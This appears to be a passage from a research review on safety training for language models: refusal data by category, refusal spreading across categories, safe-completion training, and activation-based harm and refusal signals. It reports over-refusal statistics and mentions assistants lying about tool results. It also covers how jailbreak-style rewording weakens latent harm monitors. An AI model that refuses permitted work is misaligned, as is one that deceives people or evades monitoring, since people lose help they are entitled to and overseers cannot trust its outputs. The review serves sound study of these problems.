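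Guards may also catch unseen harms more easily when the harm is visible in the wording. A request for help hurting someone is recognisable from the words alone. A request for the full text of *Pride and Prejudice* is harmless, while the same request for a recent bestseller may break the law, and telling them apart requires knowing copyright law and the publication dates. The hardest failures in MOOD also involve harm that the wording doesn't reveal. "Your playlist has been created" is a lie only if the tool returned an error, and insecure code looks like any other code to a reader who doesn't know the vulnerability. The small model that missed most violations of financial impartiality, but few involving personal information, also fits this pattern.

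This is an inference, since none of these studies was designed to test it, and some of the evidence conflicts with it. In MOOD's secret planning conversations, the assistant states its harmful intentions plainly, yet the original guard caught only 37% of those conversations. Copyright also differs from LEG's other three topics both in depending on a rule and in having no closely related topic in training, and either difference could explain the drop.

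Researchers could separate the two explanations with existing data. Annotators would rate every category in a taxonomy for how visible the harm is in the wording, and researchers would separately measure how close each category is to the rest of the training data. They would then hold out each category in turn and compare recall at the same false positive rate. Repeating the test with the held-out category's rule added to the guard's prompt would show whether written policies help most with harms that depend on a written rule.

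## Refusal training on some categories and its effect on others

Training an assistant to refuse some categories of request can also change how often it refuses others. An assistant that learns to refuse requests for political propaganda may also start refusing requests for malware. This is useful if the assistant has become better at recognising harm in general, but much less useful if it now refuses more requests of every kind, including harmless ones such as school maths problems.

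### Building refusal data by category

In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) describe how they built a small refusal dataset. They collected 529,816 harmful requests from 18 public sources and removed duplicates and near-duplicates, which left 40,961. They then defined eight categories, including self-harm, privacy and intellectual property, and wrote a policy for each. They used GPT-4o to sort the requests into these categories, then gave each request and its matching policy to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, which generated its reasoning and an answer.

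In one example, a user wants to find out where witnesses live in order to threaten them. The response contains reasoning that the harassment policy applies and that the user has stated a harmful intent, followed by a short refusal. As in OpenAI's method, the assistant learns to reproduce the reasoning and the refusal without seeing the policy, so it gets some practice at naming the kind of harm, but in ordinary prose rather than as a category code.

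GPT-4o also graded the results, and only 2,368 examples got full marks for safety, use of the right policy and sound reasoning. To cut these to 1,000, the researchers repeatedly removed examples from overrepresented groups. Each example had a discard score:

discard score = share of examples from its source × share of examples in its category.

If 40% of the remaining examples came from one source and 25% concerned crime, a crime example from that source would score 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.10. An example scored zero if either share was below average. The final set is more balanced than the original pool but not uniform, because some categories had few good examples.

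Training five reasoning models on these 1,000 examples raised their average rate of safe responses by 40 percentage points across four tests. This shows that a small dataset can have a large effect, but not that category balance caused the improvement. Wang and colleagues found that training on 1,000 examples with lower quality scores gave worse results, but they didn't test an unbalanced set of equal quality. They also left out requests that fit none of the eight categories, including politically controversial ones that countries treat differently.

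### Balanced and random samples

*Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (Pham, Thalanki and colleagues, 2025) tests category balance more directly. Fine-tuning a model on ordinary tasks can weaken its refusals, so developers often mix in some safety examples. The researchers trained Llama 2 7B on 20,000 ordinary instructions plus a small number of safety examples, chosen either at random or evenly from 14 harm categories. A scoring model then rated the replies to 700 harmful prompts from 0 (no harm) to 4 (severe harm). The average score was 2.37 when the training data included no safety examples.

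| Safety examples | Random | Balanced | Balanced, refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.16 | 2.13 | 2.07 |
| 150 | 1.48 | 1.32 | 1.19 |
| 250 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| 500 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

Balance helped most at 150 examples, although even there the margins of error overlap slightly (±0.11 for random selection and ±0.06 for balanced). By 1,000 examples the gap had narrowed to 0.04, as might be expected, since a large random sample covers most categories anyway. If a category made up 2% of the pool, a random sample of 150 would contain about three examples of it, and a balanced sample about eleven. The number of examples mattered more than their balance. Going from 150 to 250 random examples lowered the score by 0.53, while balancing the 150 lowered it by 0.16.

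The balanced and random samples may also have differed in their mix of answer types. The pool contained refusals of harmful requests, safe answers to harmful requests, needless refusals of harmless requests and ordinary helpful answers. Pham and colleagues don't report how many of each type were in either sample. A pool example such as "Demonstrate how to cook something" probably fits none of the 14 harm categories, so balanced selection may have left out more harmless requests than random selection did. When the researchers added 50 examples of one type at a time, refusals of harmful requests worked best. Some of the apparent benefit of balance could therefore come from a higher share of refusals. The researchers don't report scores for a random sample of refusals only, which would help separate the effect of balance from the effect of more refusals.

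The test prompts came from the 14 categories used for balancing. The experiment therefore shows that covering a set of categories evenly helps a little on those categories when data is scarce, but it doesn't test harms outside them.

### Two reasons why refusal spreads

Suppose a model's tendency to refuse depends on how harmful a request looks to it and on a general inclination to refuse:

log-odds of refusal = sensitivity × apparent harm + inclination.

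Refusal training on one category can raise the sensitivity, the inclination or both. In the invented example below, the model has had no training on fraud. A fraud request has an apparent harm of 2, and a harmless question containing an alarming word has 0.5. The model starts with a sensitivity of 1 and an inclination of −3.

| | Fraud request refused | Harmless question refused |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27% | 8% |
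| Sensitivity rises to 2.5 | 88% | 15% |
| Inclination rises to 0 | 88% | 62% |

The two changes look the same on a test that contains only harmful requests. Training only on refusals doesn't favour the better one, because a stronger inclination to refuse lowers the loss on every example.

In *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024) trained LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, on 500 images from their safety dataset and 5,000 ordinary examples. In one version, they removed everything related to privacy from the safety data, but the rate at which the model answered requests about unsafe privacy-related images still fell to zero.

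The result looked promising, but the researchers didn't report how the model handled harmless images of the same kind, such as a photo of a blank form. In a separate run with only safety data, the model answered 41.6% of XSTest's 250 harmless but harmful-looking prompts, down from 91.2%. Adding 5,000 ordinary examples raised this to about 81%. LLaVA's underlying language model had already had safety training, so the new data may have restored earlier refusals instead of teaching new ones.

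Refusal spread much less from text to images. When Zong and colleagues trained a model on text-only safety data, it stopped complying with a set of harmful text instructions but still answered 85% of harmful requests about harmless images, compared with 87% before.

### Training on harmful political requests alone

In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest evidence of how far refusal can spread. They wanted Qwen3-8B to refuse political manipulation, such as propaganda and targeted persuasion, but still answer factual questions about the same subjects. They divided politics into subtopics and specific aims, then generated about 40,000 harmful requests in the voices of 38 personas.

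Qwen3-8B generated its own refusals with an added instruction to refuse, and WildGuard checked whether they were valid. The first attempt produced no valid refusal for 8,009 requests (19.88%). Developers often drop such requests, but these may be the ones the model most needs to learn to refuse. Retrying with more forceful instructions reduced the failures to 79.

The researchers then trained the model on these refusals, with no harmless examples. After four passes through the data, it refused 84.75% of harmful political requests, up from 9.47%. Its average rate of unsafe responses on three benchmarks, HarmBench, StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak, fell from 26.26% to 0.14%. The benchmarks cover many kinds of harm that the training data didn't, so refusal seems to have transferred almost perfectly.

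But a model could score 0% on unsafe responses by refusing everything, and over-refusal on XSTest's 250 harmless prompts rose from 2% to 74%. The model refused these prompts almost as often as the harmful political requests it had been trained to refuse. It could still partly distinguish harmful from harmless prompts, since it answered about a quarter of the XSTest prompts while giving almost no unsafe responses. But most of the change looks like a greater tendency to refuse.

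Results with harmless training data support this. The next table shows figures after twelve passes, averaged over two runs for each trained model. For the last row, about 5,000 general harmless requests were added to the training data.

| Training data | Harmful political requests refused | Unsafe responses on broad benchmarks | XSTest over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5% | 26.3% | 2.0% |
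| Political refusals | 83.6% | 0.2% | 70.0% |
| Political refusals and harmless requests | 76.0% | 20.6% | 3.0% |

With harmless requests in the training data, the model still refused most political manipulation, but most of the improvement on other harms disappeared along with the over-refusal, leaving a reduction of about six points. This is only a rough estimate of how much real harm recognition spread to other categories, because the two trained versions also collected refusals differently, and the harmless data may have made the model more willing to answer harmful requests too.

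Training on a wider range of harms seems to work much better. López-Ávila and colleagues cite results for ThinkSafe, a similar method that uses the same base model but trains on general harmful prompts. Its unsafe rates on the three benchmarks average 5.6%, and its over-refusal rate on XSTest is 1.2%. The training setups differ, and the test prompts may too, but the gap suggests that political refusals are a poor substitute for examples of other harms.

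### Why harmless wording triggers refusals

A harmful request usually contains a lot of harmless language. A request for help making a video with fake customer testimonials, for example, might include the phrases "can you help me" and "create a video". A model that learns to refuse the request may come to associate those phrases with refusal. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) call such harmless cues "refusal triggers" in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*.

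To isolate them, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite each training request to remove only the harm. For example, a request for help breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became a question about how to retrieve documents from one legally. They then tested a version of Llama 3 from which other developers had removed most refusal behaviour, so that nearly all its refusals would come from the new training.

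The model refused only 3.6% of these harmless rewrites before training, and 100% after training on refusals alone. When harmless examples had 80% of the weight in the training loss, it still refused 71.4% of them, compared with 45.4% of looser rewrites that dropped several details. Refusal therefore spread more to requests that closely resembled the training data. This could help the model refuse requests involving an unlisted harm that shares wording with a listed one, but a politely worded request on an unfamiliar subject might contain none of the wording that triggers refusal.

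Surface cues don't explain everything. The next table compares training with about 22,000 general harmless examples to training with 248 harmless examples that resemble the harmful ones.

| Llama 3 result | Before training | With general examples | With matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths problems refused | 0% | 95.75% | 0.99% |
| Harmless but harmful-looking prompts refused | 16.83% | 99.85% | 59.21% |
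| Harmful SORRY-Bench requests answered | 85.71% | 1.36% | 7.95% |

Maths problems share little vocabulary with requests for theft or fraud, so the model's refusal of almost all of them looks more like a general inclination to refuse than a reaction to particular words. This may be because the general examples differed so much in style from the harmful ones that the model could separate them without learning about harm. It may then have refused anything that didn't look like the general examples. Matching the two sets in style would make that shortcut less useful.

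The size of the effect depends on the model and method. With general examples, a version of Qwen2.5 refused 30.4% of the maths problems. Llama 3 refused none after reinforcement learning, although it still refused 98.5% of the harmful-looking prompts. Xue and colleagues detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot". This measure is crude but probably good enough for differences this large.

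### Harmless twins in refusal training

Matched examples play the same role in refusal training that hard negatives play in classifier training. López-Ávila and colleagues built them as boundary pairs, each with one harmful and one harmless request about the same subject. In one pair, the harmless request asks what role the Australian Border Force played in a 2020 refugee policy. The harmful one asks the model to argue that the agency's enforcement of the policy was malicious and deserves condemnation.

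The second request isn't harmful under most policies, since many legitimate opinion pieces make similar arguments. The researchers acknowledge that whoever deploys the model chooses the boundary between persuasion and information. The test therefore measures whether a model can learn a given boundary and doesn't assess whether that boundary is right.

They added almost 5,000 harmless twins to the training data and tested the model on 1,539 new pairs:

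| | Without harmless twins | With harmless twins |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests refused | 32.94% | 4.16% |
| Harmful requests refused | 91.88% | 87.72% |

In this test, the model answered 443 more harmless requests and 64 more harmful ones, or about seven harmless requests for each harmful one. The ratio would be better in ordinary use, where harmless requests are far more common. Whether the trade is worth it depends on how bad the harmful answers are. A four-point drop in refusals would be much more serious for requests about biological weapons.

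The new pairs came from an earlier version of the same generation process, with different subtopics, and the researchers hadn't fully checked them for near-duplicates. Still, the benefit also appeared in a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, where harmless twins cut over-refusal on the test pairs from 82.0% to 28.7%.

The improvement was largely limited to political requests. In a version of Qwen3-8B whose training already included general harmless requests, adding twins cut over-refusal on the political pairs from 53.0% to 4.6%, but XSTest over-refusal stayed at 13.2%. The rate of unsafe responses on the broad benchmarks also barely changed, from 18.5% to 18.2%. Twins thus seem to correct the boundary only for the subject they cover, so a developer would probably need to write them for each sensitive subject. A finer taxonomy could help plan this work.

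This seems to conflict with the result on school maths, where 248 matched examples reduced refusals on an unrelated subject. The likely difference is that general harmless data had already removed most of Qwen3-8B's tendency to refuse everything. In the Llama 3 experiment, the general examples had not done that, so the matched examples could still reduce refusals broadly.

The source of the harmless answers also affects over-refusal. When López-Ávila and colleagues replaced another model's answers with Qwen3-8B's own, after checking that these weren't refusals, over-refusal on XSTest fell from 15.2% to 5.2% and unsafe responses rose modestly. There was a similar trade-off in *STAR-1*, where adding 915 harmless variants of the harmful requests raised an XSTest score for answering harmless prompts from 68.9% to 78.1% but lowered the average rate of safe responses from 94.0% to 90.3%.

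### Judging the answer instead of the request

OpenAI designed safe-completion training to avoid this trade-off by judging the harm in the assistant's answer. Its earlier policy on illicit behaviour depended on whether the user was seeking advice or instructions for wrongdoing. The newer policy depends on whether the answer would materially lower the barrier to harmful action. A broad overview of how car thieves work is therefore acceptable, but a detailed guide isn't. If the user clearly states harmful intent, the model should still refuse.

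The initial training examples show three kinds of response: a full answer, a safe answer that leaves out operational detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. The reward in reinforcement learning is helpfulness multiplied by safety, so a detailed answer that scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety gets a reward of 0.18, while an overview that scores 0.6 and 1 gets 0.6. Refusing a suspicious request doesn't automatically get the highest reward, so training is less likely to make the model refuse more requests of every kind.

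Yuan and colleagues compared this method with refusal training by testing two otherwise matched models on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. About 67% of the prompts concerned illicit activity, 14% hate, 9% erotic content and 10% sensitive information, such as personal data. The model trained with this method was as safe as the other or safer in most categories, with the clearest gains on ambiguous requests about illicit activity and openly malicious requests about hate. It was slightly less safe on openly malicious requests about illicit activity, although the researchers think the additional failures were mostly less severe. Its safe answers were more helpful in every category.

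Human reviewers who didn't see OpenAI's policies judged 90% of the new model's answers safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the new model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained one in 30%. These figures come only from prompts about illicit activity.

Categories still matter in this method because the safety score depends on the written policy for the prompt's category. *SHARD* (Manoranjan, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested how much category-specific guidance helps a model write safe and helpful answers. The model rewrites a sensitive request to bring out a possible legitimate need, improves its original answer accordingly, and then trains on the improved answers. The researchers gave the model eleven general principles and separate guidelines for each of five harm categories.

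They then removed parts of this guidance for two Qwen3.5 models. Each figure below is the percentage of comparisons in which a judge rated the new answer more helpful, minus the percentage in which it rated the original more helpful.

| Model and test | All guidelines | General principles only | No guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9B, Do-Not-Answer | +41.2 | +28.1 | +44.7 |
| 9B, LinguaSafe | +60.3 | +36.7 | +53.1 |
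| 27B, Do-Not-Answer | +64.4 | +64.7 | +62.0 |
| 27B, LinguaSafe | +72.9 | +60.9 | +64.0 |

Adding category guidelines to the general principles helped in three of the four cases. But the models did nearly as well with no guidelines, and in one case slightly better. The category guidelines may mostly have compensated for principles that were too abstract to be useful. Manoranjan and colleagues found almost no difference in harmfulness between the versions, so the experiment is about helpfulness rather than detecting more kinds of harm.

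Judging the answer could help with unlisted harms because a model can assess whether an answer would make serious harm easier without first categorising the request. Even if it fails to recognise a harmful request, it may still leave out the most dangerous details. On biology prompts, 42.7% of the unsafe answers from o3, an earlier refusal-trained model, carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 14.7% of those from GPT-5, although the two models differ in much more than their safety training.

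Yuan and colleagues didn't leave any category out of training, so whether this works for unlisted harms is still untested. It should work best for topics such as weapons or hacking, where the danger is in the practical details. Leaving out details helps less with political propaganda, which can be harmful even if it contains no instructions and every statement in it is true.

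## Shared and category-specific harm signals inside language models

Whether safety training carries over to unlisted harms depends partly on how a language model represents harm internally. If requests about fraud, drugs and weapons produce a common signal, a model that learns to act on that signal could catch a new harm that produces it. If each kind of harm has its own signal, developers need examples of each kind. Researchers can look for both kinds of signal by measuring a model's internal state as it processes a prompt.

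### Activations and directions

A language model splits text into tokens and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for each token, called activations. In Llama-3.1-8B, each list has 4,096 numbers. The classifier in *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) sorts prompts into harmful and benign using only the final layer's activations.

The list can be thought of as a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions, and a direction as an arrow in that space. A simple way to find a direction for harm is to subtract one average from another:

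harm vector = average activations on harmful prompts − average activations on harmless prompts.

A prompt whose activations lie far along this arrow resembles the harmful examples more than the harmless ones.

*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) traces a learned harm direction through the layers of Llama-3.1-8B. On a scale from −1 to 1, scores for harmful prompts stay near zero until about layer 8, then rise steadily and end above roughly 0.4. Scores for harmless prompts stay around zero throughout. The pattern also appeared in three other model families and across varied kinds of harm, which suggests a common signal. But the direction was learned from WildGuardMix, which covers many kinds of harm, so the result doesn't test whether it generalizes to a kind absent from the training data.

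### Removing the general part of a category

Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, studied what is left of a category's signal without the part it shares with harm in general. They used versions of Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Their eleven categories came from an existing taxonomy, CatQA:

- illegal activity
- child abuse
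- hate, harassment and violence
- malware
- physical harm
- economic harm
- fraud and deception
- adult content
- political campaigning
- privacy violation
- tailored financial advice

For each category, the researchers built 100 pairs of similar prompts, one harmful and one harmless. In one pair, both prompts ask for a plan for a hidden indoor growing operation, but one is for illegal cannabis and the other for heirloom tomatoes. The researchers kept only pairs where the model refused the harmful prompt and answered the harmless one. The difference between the averages for the harmful and harmless prompts gave a vector c for each category. Another 100 pairs, drawn from all eleven categories, gave a general harm vector g.

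They then subtracted the part of c that points along g:

r = c − (c · ĝ) ĝ,

where ĝ is g shortened or stretched to length 1. They call r the category residual.

Suppose activations had only two numbers, the general vector was g = (3, 4), and the fraud vector was c = (7, 1). The length of g is 5, so ĝ = (0.6, 0.8). The fraud vector extends 7 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 5 units along ĝ, so its general part is 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). The residual is (7, 1) − (3, 4) = (4, −3). It is perpendicular to g because 3 × 4 + 4 × (−3) = 0, so moving along it doesn't change the general harm score at that layer.

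A residual may have nothing to do with harm. Cannabis and tomatoes differ in topic as well as legality, so the residual for illegal activity could represent drugs. Park and colleagues tested this with steering, adding each residual to the model's activations while it processed harmless prompts and measuring how its answers changed.

### Steering harmless prompts

In one test, each model answered "Certainly" or "No" when asked whether a harmless request could cause harm. The residuals for hate and adult content produced the most additional "Certainly" answers in all three models. Those for child abuse, physical harm, illegal activity and privacy had smaller effects. The other five, including fraud and malware, had little or no effect, so they seem to represent mainly the topic.

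In another test, the researchers gave the model the harmless requests directly and counted how many it now refused. They ranked the eleven categories by the size of each effect and compared the rankings between models. A rank correlation of 1 means two models rank the categories in the same order, and 0 means their rankings are unrelated.

| Models compared | Judged harmful | Refused |
|---|---|---|
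| Gemma and Llama | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| Gemma and Qwen | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Llama and Qwen | 0.89 | 0.59 |

The residuals that make a request seem harmful are very similar across the models, but those that lead to refusal vary more. The adult-content residual caused the most refusals in Gemma and Qwen but only the fifth most in Llama. A plausible explanation is that models learn similar things about harm from similar pretraining data, while refusal depends more on each developer's safety training. With eleven categories, though, a correlation of 0.59 is weak evidence of a common order. Effect sizes also can't be compared between models, because Qwen needed a stronger push than the other two before its answers changed much.

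These results are only indirect evidence about unlisted harms. The general vector may capture most of what makes fraud and malware requests harmful, in which case a coarse signal could be enough to detect new harms like them. Some of what makes hate and adult content harmful lies outside that vector, so a detector that used only the vector might miss it. But the vector was built from examples of all eleven categories, so none of them was new. Steering a harmless prompt also shows only that an added signal can change the model's answer, and a real request involving an unfamiliar harm may not produce that signal.

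A more direct test could use Park and colleagues' pairs, building the general vector from ten categories and checking how well it separates harmful from harmless prompts in the eleventh.

The general and specific signals also interact. When the researchers added a residual at one layer, the activations in later layers usually moved towards the general harm vector, and by more than when they added random vectors at right angles to it. Later layers may therefore turn evidence about a particular kind of harm into a general harm signal. This fits a warning in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* that intervening on one direction can still affect another at right angles to it.

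### Recognising harm and refusing it

Qwen gives the clearest example of a model judging a request harmful without refusing it:

| Residual added to Qwen | Increase in "harmful" judgements | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Hate, harassment and violence | 60.6 points | 1.0% |
| Illegal activity | 5.1 points | 7.1% |

The hate residual made Qwen call most of the harmless requests potentially harmful, but Qwen almost never refused them. The illegal-activity residual had a much smaller effect on judgements but caused more refusals. All four figures are consistent with a set of 99 prompts, so the difference in refusals is probably seven prompts against one, and is much less reliable than the difference in judgements. Generally, the more a residual raised harmful judgements, the more it also raised refusals, with rank correlations between 0.81 and 0.94 within each model, so the contrast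 between these two residuals is an exception.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues distinguished a harmfulness signal from a refusal signal in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) by comparing activations at two points in the prompt. When the model went on to answer a harmful request, the activations at the last token of the user's instruction still resembled those for other harmful requests. At the last token before the reply, which follows the fixed formatting that ends the user's turn, they resembled those for requests the model accepts.

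Steering experiments supported the distinction between the harm and refusal directions. Pushing the model's activations along either direction could make it refuse harmless requests. But when the researchers asked the model whether a harmless request could cause harm, pushing along the harm direction changed its answer from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing along the refusal direction mostly left it at "No".

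Zhao and colleagues also found that harm directions vary more between risk categories than refusal directions do. A common refusal signal could help explain why training on political requests alone made a model refuse so many others. It also means that a model may answer a request involving an unlisted harm either because it doesn't represent the request as harmful or because it does but still fails to refuse. Counting refusals doesn't distinguish between these causes.

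### Using the harm signal as a monitor

If a model represents a request as harmful even when it complies, a monitor could detect this from the model's activations. Zhao and colleagues built such a monitor, Latent Guard, which compares the activations at the end of the user's instruction with the average activations for harmful and harmless examples. On one model, it correctly classified 75% of harmful prompts that used persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3.

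Later tests were less favourable. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) examined 15 models and confirmed that the signal at the end of the instruction is largely independent of whether a model refuses, while the signal just before the reply follows that decision. They then reworded harmful requests with slang, persuasive arguments and jailbreak tactics, and added harmless prompts with alarming words or similar disguises. For each model, they set every detector's threshold so that it flagged the same share of harmless prompts as the model refused, typically about 4.5%.

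| Detector | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|
| Latent Guard, at the end of the instruction | 23% |
| Classifier based on word frequencies | 24% |
| Linear probe trained on 4,000 examples | 32% |
| The model's own refusals | 32% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 40% |
| Latent Guard, just before the reply | 44% |

The linear probe did about as well as the model's refusals, and Latent Guard in its original position did worse. So the independent harm signal exists, but rewording can weaken it. This also matters for unlisted harms, which people won't phrase like the training examples.

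Latent Guard caught the most when it read activations just before the reply, but at that point it mainly detects that the model is about to refuse. Some of its advantage also comes from the researchers counting refusals by searching for stock phrases. Of 135 sampled replies to harmful prompts that this method counted as answers, only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the rest were partial or sanitised answers, or refusals worded differently.

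The activations contained some information that general-purpose text representations lacked. On persuasive rewordings, the probe ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones more reliably in all 15 models than a classifier trained on the same examples using those representations.

### How much the categories share

Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) make the strongest case for one common direction in *Death by a Thousand Directions*. They trained 55 linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B, one for each CatQA subcategory, such as employment scams or weapons. Each probe's weights form a direction. In every layer but one, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of the total squared length of all 55.

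This could still be consistent with Park and colleagues' residuals. If the vectors are equally long, the remaining 5% of squared length corresponds to an average residual of up to about 22% of each vector's length, since √0.05 ≈ 0.22. New probes also remained accurate after Shah and colleagues removed the original probes' directions from the activations, so one direction doesn't contain all the information.

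The common direction may also represent something other than harm. Each probe was trained to distinguish only ten harmful prompts from ordinary instructions in another dataset, Alpaca, so it could partly detect differences in style. The probes averaged 90% accuracy on held-out prompts of the same kind but 65% on other datasets, and the weapons probe at one layer gave high scores to "Halifax" and "Fairfield". More broadly, *Safety Subspaces are Not Distinct* found no set of directions in five open models that controls only safety, and found that safe and unsafe prompts activated overlapping representations.

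Maruyama and Pace, in *Harmfulness Directions in Olmo*, found both shared and separate structure. They calculated harm vectors for seven categories at 39 stages in the training of Olmo 3 7B, whose developers released intermediate versions. Violence, drug crime, financial crime and other non-violent crime stayed relatively close to the general harm vector. Privacy was furthest from it, followed by hate speech.

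These relationships mostly settled within the first few thousand steps of pretraining, long before any safety training. Training on example conversations later moved privacy and hate speech somewhat closer to general harm, but the categories never merged. If other models develop the same way, much of the structure that fine-grained safety labels might teach already exists when safety training begins.

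Maruyama and Pace also give a reason to distrust high scores from this kind of measurement. Their vectors separated harmful prompts from Alpaca instructions very well even in an untrained model, which was possible only because the two sets differed in wording and format. On prompts designed to remove those cues, the untrained model performed close to chance.

### Ten Aegis categories in hidden states

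Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, tested how well a model's activations distinguish kinds of harm. They trained a linear readout to predict ten Aegis 2.0 categories from Qwen2.5-7B's activations at the last token of the prompt. They used 10,583 harmful prompts for training and 982 others for testing.

The metric was the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which doesn't depend on a threshold. For hate, AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen hate prompt gets a higher hate score than a randomly chosen non-hate prompt.

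| Category | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Hate | 0.972 |
| Privacy | 0.963 |
| Criminal planning | 0.961 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.949 |
| Sexual content | 0.943 |
| Profanity | 0.938 |
| Controlled substances | 0.937 |
| Guns and illegal weapons | 0.918 |
| Violence | 0.904 |
| Harassment | 0.889 |

The average was 0.937. It was already 0.903 at the first layer tested and rose only slightly in deeper layers, so the readout could achieve most of its performance with information available early in the model, probably from the prompts' vocabulary.

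Every prompt in this test was harmful, so the readout only had to identify the kind of harm. It might also give a high score for guns to a harmless question about storing a hunting rifle. Distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones is harder when both are about the same topic. Mishra and colleagues cite a study in which the AUROC of activation probes fell to between 0.59 and 0.69 on such matched pairs.

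Howard and colleagues trained only the readout and left Qwen unchanged, so the model's activations distinguished these categories without new training on Aegis labels. This supports the earlier point that a guard built on a pretrained model doesn't need fine labels to tell kinds of harm apart, although they might help it use that information. None of these studies compared activations from the same model trained with coarse and with fine labels, so they don't show whether a finer taxonomy strengthens the general harm signal or the category-specific ones, or makes little difference to either.
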